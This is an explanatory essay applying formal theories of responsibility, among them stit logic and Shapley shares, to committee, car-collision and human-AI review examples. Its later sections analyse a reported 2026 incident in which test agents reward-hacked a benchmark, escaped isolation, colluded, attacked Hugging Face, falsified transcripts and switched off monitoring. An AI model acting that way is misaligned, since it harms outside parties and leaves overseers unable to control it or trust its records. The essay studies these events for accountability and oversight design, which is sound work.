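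In one example, seven committee members vote on a bill that needs four votes to pass, and five vote no. No single no-voter could have passed the bill by switching, so none is passively responsible even with the other votes held fixed. Member 1, who voted no, believed that each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believed that *n* members applying social pressure could raise everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points, at a cost of 100*n*. Switching her own vote would have cost a further 2,000.

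If all seven had applied pressure, the other six would each have had a 95 per cent chance of voting yes. The bill's chance of passing would have risen by about 0.453 even without her vote. The cost is 700, and the published figures fit N = 5,000, so the group's degree is 0.453 × 4,300/5,000 ≈ 0.390. Friedenberg and Halpern vary one belief or act at a time:

| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's degree | Member's own degree |
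|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | switching her vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | pressure adds only 3*n* points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 5 | others have a 40 per cent chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 6 bears a little blame even though she voted for the bill, because she could have put pressure on the others. Member 3's share is higher than member 1's, although the group's is lower. This is because her own vote matters more when pressure works less well. Each row uses that member's beliefs, so the last column does not add up to a total for the committee. A court would have to choose one set of beliefs for everyone.

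One can also question whether blame can be divided at all. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared some group outcomes to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, not from a measurable amount contributed by each. Courts sometimes hold each wrongdoer liable for all the damage. Friedenberg and Halpern answer that liability serves other purposes too, such as ensuring that victims receive payment when one wrongdoer has no money. Their answer is reasonable, but it means that a 0.01 share of the blame does not by itself justify one hundredth of the penalty.

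### Two cars in the snow

Mu and Najib apply the Shapley value to the junction. In their version, if the westbound car brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and if the northbound car brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash. Both are responsible under a form of the NESS test, so its yes-or-no answer does not distinguish them.

To measure their shares, Mu and Najib assign a value to every set of agents. They keep the acts of the agents in the set as they actually were, let everyone outside the set do whatever makes the crash least likely, and take the resulting probability of a crash:

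| Cars whose acts stay fixed | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| neither | both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| westbound only | northbound brakes | 0.6 |
| northbound only | westbound brakes | 0.2 |
| both | nothing left to choose | 1 |

There are two orders in which the cars can join. If the westbound car joins first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6, adding 0.48, and the northbound car then adds 0.4. If the northbound car joins first, it adds 0.08, and the westbound car then adds 0.8. The averages are:

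- *Westbound car:* (0.48 + 0.8)/2 = 0.64
- *Northbound car:* (0.08 + 0.4)/2 = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that the cars would have collided even if both had braked, and nobody is responsible for it. If both had braked and still slid into each other, each share would be 0.

The westbound car bears more responsibility because, by not braking, it gave up an 80 per cent chance of stopping, while the northbound car gave up only a 40 per cent chance. In general, if the cars' brakes fail with probabilities *f* and *g*, the first car's share is (1 − *f*)(1 + *g*)/2. A car's share rises as its own brakes become more reliable and as the other car's become less reliable. If the northbound car could always stop, its share would rise to 0.6 and the westbound car's would fall to 0.4.

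This matches the common view that those who can easily prevent harm have less excuse for not doing so. But it also means that a manufacturer could reduce its car's responsibility by fitting worse brakes. If the westbound car's brakes were as poor as the northbound car's, its share would drop from 0.64 to 0.32. To prevent this, the model would need to include the earlier decisions about brakes and speed as separate acts.

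The calculation depends on the assumption that agents outside the set try to prevent the crash. Mu and Najib justify this assumption with the idea that an agent is responsible if it had an alternative that could have prevented the outcome. They suggest assuming the opposite when the outcome is desirable. The opposite assumption would be useless for a crash, because a car outside the set would always go, which would make every value in the table 1 and both shares 0.

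A more serious alternative is to assume that outsiders behave as they usually do. Suppose each car normally goes half the time. The shares are then 0.36 and 0.16, so the westbound car still bears more, but the total falls from 0.88 to 0.52. If instead the westbound car usually goes nine times in ten, and the northbound car always brakes except on this occasion, the westbound car's share falls to about 0.06 and the northbound car's rises to about 0.38. This approach therefore treats habitual recklessness as an excuse, which is a good reason to compare the cars' acts with the best they could have done.

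However, the assumption also implies that outsiders can coordinate perfectly and without effort. The 100 fishermen would each get a share of 0.01 even if they could not communicate, whereas Friedenberg and Halpern would reduce the shares almost to 0. Mu and Najib's method is therefore better suited to machines whose designers could have arranged for them to coordinate than to strangers.

One general property they claim does not hold, namely that if one outcome implies a second, avoidable outcome, an agent's share for the second is at least as large as its share for the first. On a dry road where both cars go, the westbound car's share for "the westbound car goes" is 1, but its share for "at least one car goes" is only 0.5, because the other car would also have brought that about. The mistake does not affect the shares for the crash.

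### Trading reward against responsibility

If agents know how others will divide responsibility, they can take this into account before they act. Mu and Najib give each agent a utility equal to its expected payoff minus λ times its share of responsibility, where λ sets how much responsibility counts. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, allowing each car to brake with some probability.

In their numerical example, λ is 10, and they report an equilibrium in which the westbound car brakes with probability 0.42 and the northbound car with probability 0.625. But the formulas behind these figures imply that the crash has probability 0 when neither car brakes, while their earlier calculation correctly makes it 1. Their definition of responsibility, combined with ordinary expected payoffs, gives different results (as before, the westbound and northbound cars get 3 and 1 for braking, 2 and 3 for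 going, and lose 3 and 1 in a crash):

| | Chance of a crash | Payoffs (westbound, northbound) | Responsibility (westbound, northbound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both brake | 0.12 | 2.64, 0.88 | 0, 0 |
| Only westbound brakes | 0.2 | 2.4, 2.8 | 0, 0.08 |
| Only northbound brakes | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.48, 0 |
| Neither brakes | 1 | −1, 2 | 0.64, 0.24 |

The westbound car does better by braking, whatever the northbound car does, even if responsibility has no weight. Since the westbound car brakes, the northbound car gets 2.8 − 0.08λ by going and 0.88 by braking, so it goes unless λ is more than 24. With λ at 10, awareness of responsibility doesn't change what either car does, and the probability of a crash is 0.2. With λ above 24, both cars brake and the probability falls to 0.12.

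The penalty has to be so large because the northbound car's share of responsibility is only 0.08 when the other car brakes. Mu and Najib calculate responsibility from the strategies rather than the outcome, so the share stays at 0.08 even when the cars collide. Making both cars brake lowers their combined payoff from 5.2 to 3.52, and those payoffs already include the cars' losses from a crash. A higher λ is therefore an improvement only if the payoffs leave out other harm, such as harm to passengers or bystanders, and λ should then reflect that harm.

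Mu and Najib also build the shares into a logic for stating what groups of agents can achieve, with what probability and at what reward. They prove that checking a formula of this logic against a model is in PSPACE, so the memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, although the running time may grow exponentially. The same upper bound holds for the logic without responsibility, and for computing equilibria when the agents' goals are to reach or avoid some state. In practice, the number of agents is likely to be the main obstacle, because calculating one agent's share directly involves comparing every set of the other agents. There are two such sets at the junction, 512 with ten cars and more than 500 million with thirty.

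## Applying the definitions to AI agents beside people and other systems

The junction example stipulated which agents there were, what each could do, how good each outcome was, how likely each act was and whether the agents chose independently. For a working system of AI agents, the modeller has to gather this information from the system's design and from records of what it did.

An incident in July 2026 makes a good test case. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of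 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be solved in the intended way. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test scored them, so that they could cheat on it.

### Agents and options

A stit model starts with a list of agents. One could list every run separately, since each chose its own acts. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a single research model, so one could also treat that model as one agent acting in many places. It is also unclear where one agent ends and the next begins. The agent that set up the main message board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. In stit these are two agents, and a modeller who counted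 them as one would hold that agent responsible for everything either did.

The list should also include the people who decided to launch the runs. Adding an agent can change the verdict on the others, as adding the Legislature changed the verdict on the Board in Barry Beach's case.

The next step is to identify the agent's options. A language model picks its words partly at random, so at almost any point there is some small chance that it will refuse to continue. That makes refusal possible in the stit sense, even if it would happen only once in a billion runs. How agents actually behave is better evidence of their options. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, METR found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. The rest did not, so staying out was a real option for agents of this kind.

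### Values and probabilities

The agents and their developer did not share values. If the value of a history is the number of tasks that the scorer marks as passed, then an agent with an impossible task can gain only by cheating, and the group ought to find a cheat that works for everyone. The same problem arose with the drone whose rewards sent it across the playground.

The agents resembled Regan's cooperators in one respect. They looked for others willing to help, agreed on joint plans and carried out their own parts. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. Regan's procedure helps agents work together to achieve whatever they value, which is an improvement only if their values are good.

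The agents also wrongly believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the answers the agents had already worked out would have earned full marks. If only the score mattered, the agents objectively ought to have submitted those answers at once. Their days of further effort made sense only given what they believed, so "they ought to have kept working" could be true only in the belief-based sense.

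OpenAI would have needed to know how likely the agents were to break out to work out its own expectation-based obligation. Testing one agent at a time would have given too low a figure, because the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. Earlier events were better evidence. Agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and on 26 June one gained administrator access to an internal server. An outage on 4 July led to an investigation, after which OpenAI replaced the server and restarted its experiments on 7 July. These events do not give an exact probability, but a rough range can be enough to settle what an agent ought to do, as it was at the junction.

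### Independence among copies

Weak independence requires only that every combination of simultaneous choices is possible. It probably holds for copies of a model that choose partly at random, since one copy may refuse while another continues. If a copy always gave the same output for the same input, it would have only one choice cell. Independence would then hold trivially, but the copy would never see to anything in the deliberative sense.

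Strong independence is more doubtful. It implies that if one agent had refused to join the attack, the others would still have done what they did. That depends on why the agent would have refused. Its copies would have carried on as before if it had refused only by chance, but most of the others would have refused too if the cause was that OpenAI had trained the model differently.

Independence covers only simultaneous choices, but messages link choices made at different times. An agent that reads a request and then complies is responding to an earlier act, so the request belongs at an earlier moment in the tree. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that originated with one coordinator. A model in which all the agents choose once, simultaneously, would leave out this sequence.

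Even without messages, how one copy behaves is evidence about how the others will behave. METR noticed that agents often understood cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A developer who treated the agents' choices as independent, as in Broersen's model, would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that hundreds would join an attack at once.

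### Finding the decisive mistake

Judging responsibility afterwards also requires knowing who did what. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed automating this for teams of language-model agents. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams, most designed by an algorithm and the rest built by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before discussing them.

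Zhang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, look for the same agent and step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages their results over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Found the responsible agent | Found the decisive step |
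|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The method that was best at identifying the agent was worse than chance at finding the step, and the method that was best at finding the step was only slightly better than chance. The methods were more useful when applied to many failures. For the hand-built team, all three correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures. An engineer could use that result to decide which part to repair, but it would not justify blaming that agent for a particular failure.

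GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer methods have improved on these results. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares, for both kinds of team. But for all of these methods, finding the step is still much harder than finding the agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gives one reason, which is that an agent may act many times in one log, so a guess can name the right agent but the wrong step.

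The accuracy figures also depend on a particular definition of responsibility. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. They leave the earlier steps unchanged but adjust the later ones to be correct too. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

This resembles passive responsibility but is weaker than Shi's version, which requires that the agent could have guaranteed success whatever the later agents did. Suppose company A dumps its waste in the river first and company B second, and either load alone would kill the fish. If A had held back, B's waste would still have killed them. If we apply the definition literally, we also correct B's later act, so A made the decisive mistake and B made none. If we instead hold B's act fixed, neither mistake is decisive and there is a responsibility gap.

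The definition also assumes that only one agent acts at a time, so it does not cover simultaneous choices like those at the junction. Because it always selects the earliest mistake, it rules out shared responsibility, although Zhang and colleagues note that several agents often make mistakes in the same run.

A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, replaces the imagined correction with an experiment. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the inserted error passes a but-for test. The test still doesn't show whether a second agent should have caught the error. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer, which at least allows for shared responsibility.

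None of these methods would be easy to apply to the July attack. They look for the mistake that made a task fail, whereas many of the attackers' harmful acts succeeded. The records were also less reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although it saw only small-scale tests of this technique. The investigators had far more material than people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, whose errors sometimes went unnoticed for a while. Most of this analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

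### A person and an AI system deciding together

Many organisations now use a similar arrangement, in which an AI system does the first check and a person approves the result. Mu and Najib's method can divide responsibility between the two. In an invented example, the AI system would miss a certain error one time in ten if it checked carefully, and the person would miss it half the time, with the two chances independent. Neither checks, and the error gets through.

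| Whose failure to check stays fixed | Chance that the error gets through |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| AI system only | 0.5 |
| person only | 0.1 |
| both | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders of joining gives the AI system a share of (0.45 + 0.9)/2 = 0.675 and the person a share of (0.05 + 0.5)/2 = 0.275. The person gave the final approval but has the smaller share, because even a careful check would often have missed the error. Adding a human reviewer therefore moves most of the causal responsibility to that person only if they are good at finding such errors.

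The shares again depend on whether the person and the AI system catch errors independently. If the person can catch only errors that the AI system would also catch, a check by both still misses one error in ten, and the shares fall to 0.65 and 0.25.

These shares measure only what each side's act contributed. If the AI system had falsely reported that it had checked, the person's share would still be 0.275, but the person would have a much better excuse.

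### Who was responsible for the July attack

The verdicts for the break-in at Hugging Face depend on whether we consider one agent, the group or the developer:

| | A typical participant | The 700 together | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active responsibility | no | yes, if Hugging Face could not have stopped them | no, if the agents could have refused |
| Open passive responsibility | no | yes | yes |
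| Open probabilistic responsibility | yes, if joining helped at all | yes | yes |

A typical participant could not have prevented the break-in, because hundreds of others would have continued. Even the founder of the main message board may not have been essential, since other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Individual agents were responsible for narrower outcomes. For example, one agent found working login credentials and posted them, so it saw to it that the others had them.

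As with the fishermen, each agent's individual degree of blameworthiness is close to zero. Dividing the group's blame equally would give each agent about 0.0014, which understates the coordinators' role. Shapley shares could reflect their larger role, but calculating them directly for 700 agents would be impossible in practice.

OpenAI is passively responsible because it could have prevented the attack by not launching the runs. It also had less drastic options, such as not turning off the classifiers that screen GPT-5.6 Sol's activity for hacking. METR thinks these classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails it uses for released products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

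OpenAI's active responsibility depends on whether we count the AI systems as agents. If an agent sees to it at some moment, in the deliberative sense, that the break-in happens, then the break-in must fail to happen on some other history through that moment. All histories through that moment are undivided at the earlier time of the launch, so they belong to the same choice cell. Launching the runs therefore did not guarantee that an agent would later see to the break-in. Treating AI systems as agents with real alternatives removes their developer's active responsibility but does not affect its passive responsibility.

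California's lawsuit against OpenAI does not rely on a guarantee. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes to its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

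In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's terms, the allegation that an attack was foreseeable concerns the probability OpenAI should have assigned to one. The earlier incidents support the state's case. In OpenAI's favour, it had investigated the outage and dealt with the weakness it found before restarting the tests. Its point about other laboratories does not affect its causal responsibility, but could affect what a court considers a reasonable precaution.

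### More than causal responsibility

At a press conference, Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Holding OpenAI responsible leaves open whether the agents were also responsible in more than the causal sense.

There is some evidence that the agents were responsible in Ramírez Abarca's informational and motivational senses, which require knowledge and intention. Their written reasoning bears on both. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. A person who joined a burglary after writing down the same reasoning would have little excuse.

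The main objection is that the formal definitions take agency for granted. A modeller could ascribe knowledge and intentions, as these logics define them, to a thermostat. Satisfying the formulas therefore cannot show that something deserves blame.

Blame also usually involves someone who can answer for what happened. Many of the July runs ended on 12 July, before the investigation began, and the agents had no money to compensate anyone. An apology from an agent would not prove much either, since *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* found that agents' reports about responsibility had little connection with their behavior.

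A developer has good reason to retrain or withdraw a dangerous model whether or not it deserves blame, just as a garage replaces faulty brakes. This is true even if, as a defender could argue, the responsible agent is the underlying model, which outlasts any single run and can learn from correction. For now, whether the agents were responsible in the fuller sense seems to matter little in practice. Only people and companies can pay damages, explain their decisions to a court and change how the next test works.

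### Assigning duties without assigning blame

A logical specification can still state each party's duties and identify breaches. The European Union's AI Act has this kind of structure, and *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) analyses which kinds of logic could represent it. The Act requires that high-risk AI systems comply with certain standards, which the paper translates as a statement about what ought to be. The paper suggests stit logic for the duties the Act gives to particular parties, such as the providers and importers of those systems.

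Some of the duties arise only after a breach. If a provider has reason to think that its system does not comply, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. One party's breach can also create a duty for another. If an organisation that certifies AI systems no longer meets the requirements that apply to it, the authority that appointed it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its appointment.

Software cannot yet check such rules reliably in stit logic. Lawniczak encoded one temporal deontic version in a proof assistant, a program for checking formal proofs. The program proved most of the axioms and refuted none, but an automatic search found no model to confirm that they are consistent. The logic may have only infinite models, which the search tool cannot handle. A simpler logic with an added stit-like operator was easier to use, but its more flexible version had difficulty with duties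 that arise when another duty is breached.

For a test like the one in July, a specification could include three duties:

1. Each AI agent ought to see to it that it stays within the test environment.
2. If an agent leaves the environment, the monitoring system ought to stop it and alert the staff.
3. The developer ought to see to it that the probability of a harmful escape stays below a stated limit.

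The first duty concerns only the agent's own conduct, which it can control. No typical participant could control what happened to Hugging Face. Each of the 700 would have breached the duty by joining the attack, however little its act contributed, so investigators could identify the breaches without calculating how much each one contributed to the outcome. The third duty applies before anything goes wrong, so a developer could breach it even if every agent happened to behave well.

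Stating the first duty does not ensure compliance. ExploitGym's instructions limited the agents to the specified flaw, but the agents put great effort into getting around this rule. The second duty depends on a monitor that the agents cannot disable. Boone reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Since ought implies can, a disabled monitor has no duty to stop anyone, so the specification must also oblige the developer to protect the monitor before the test begins.
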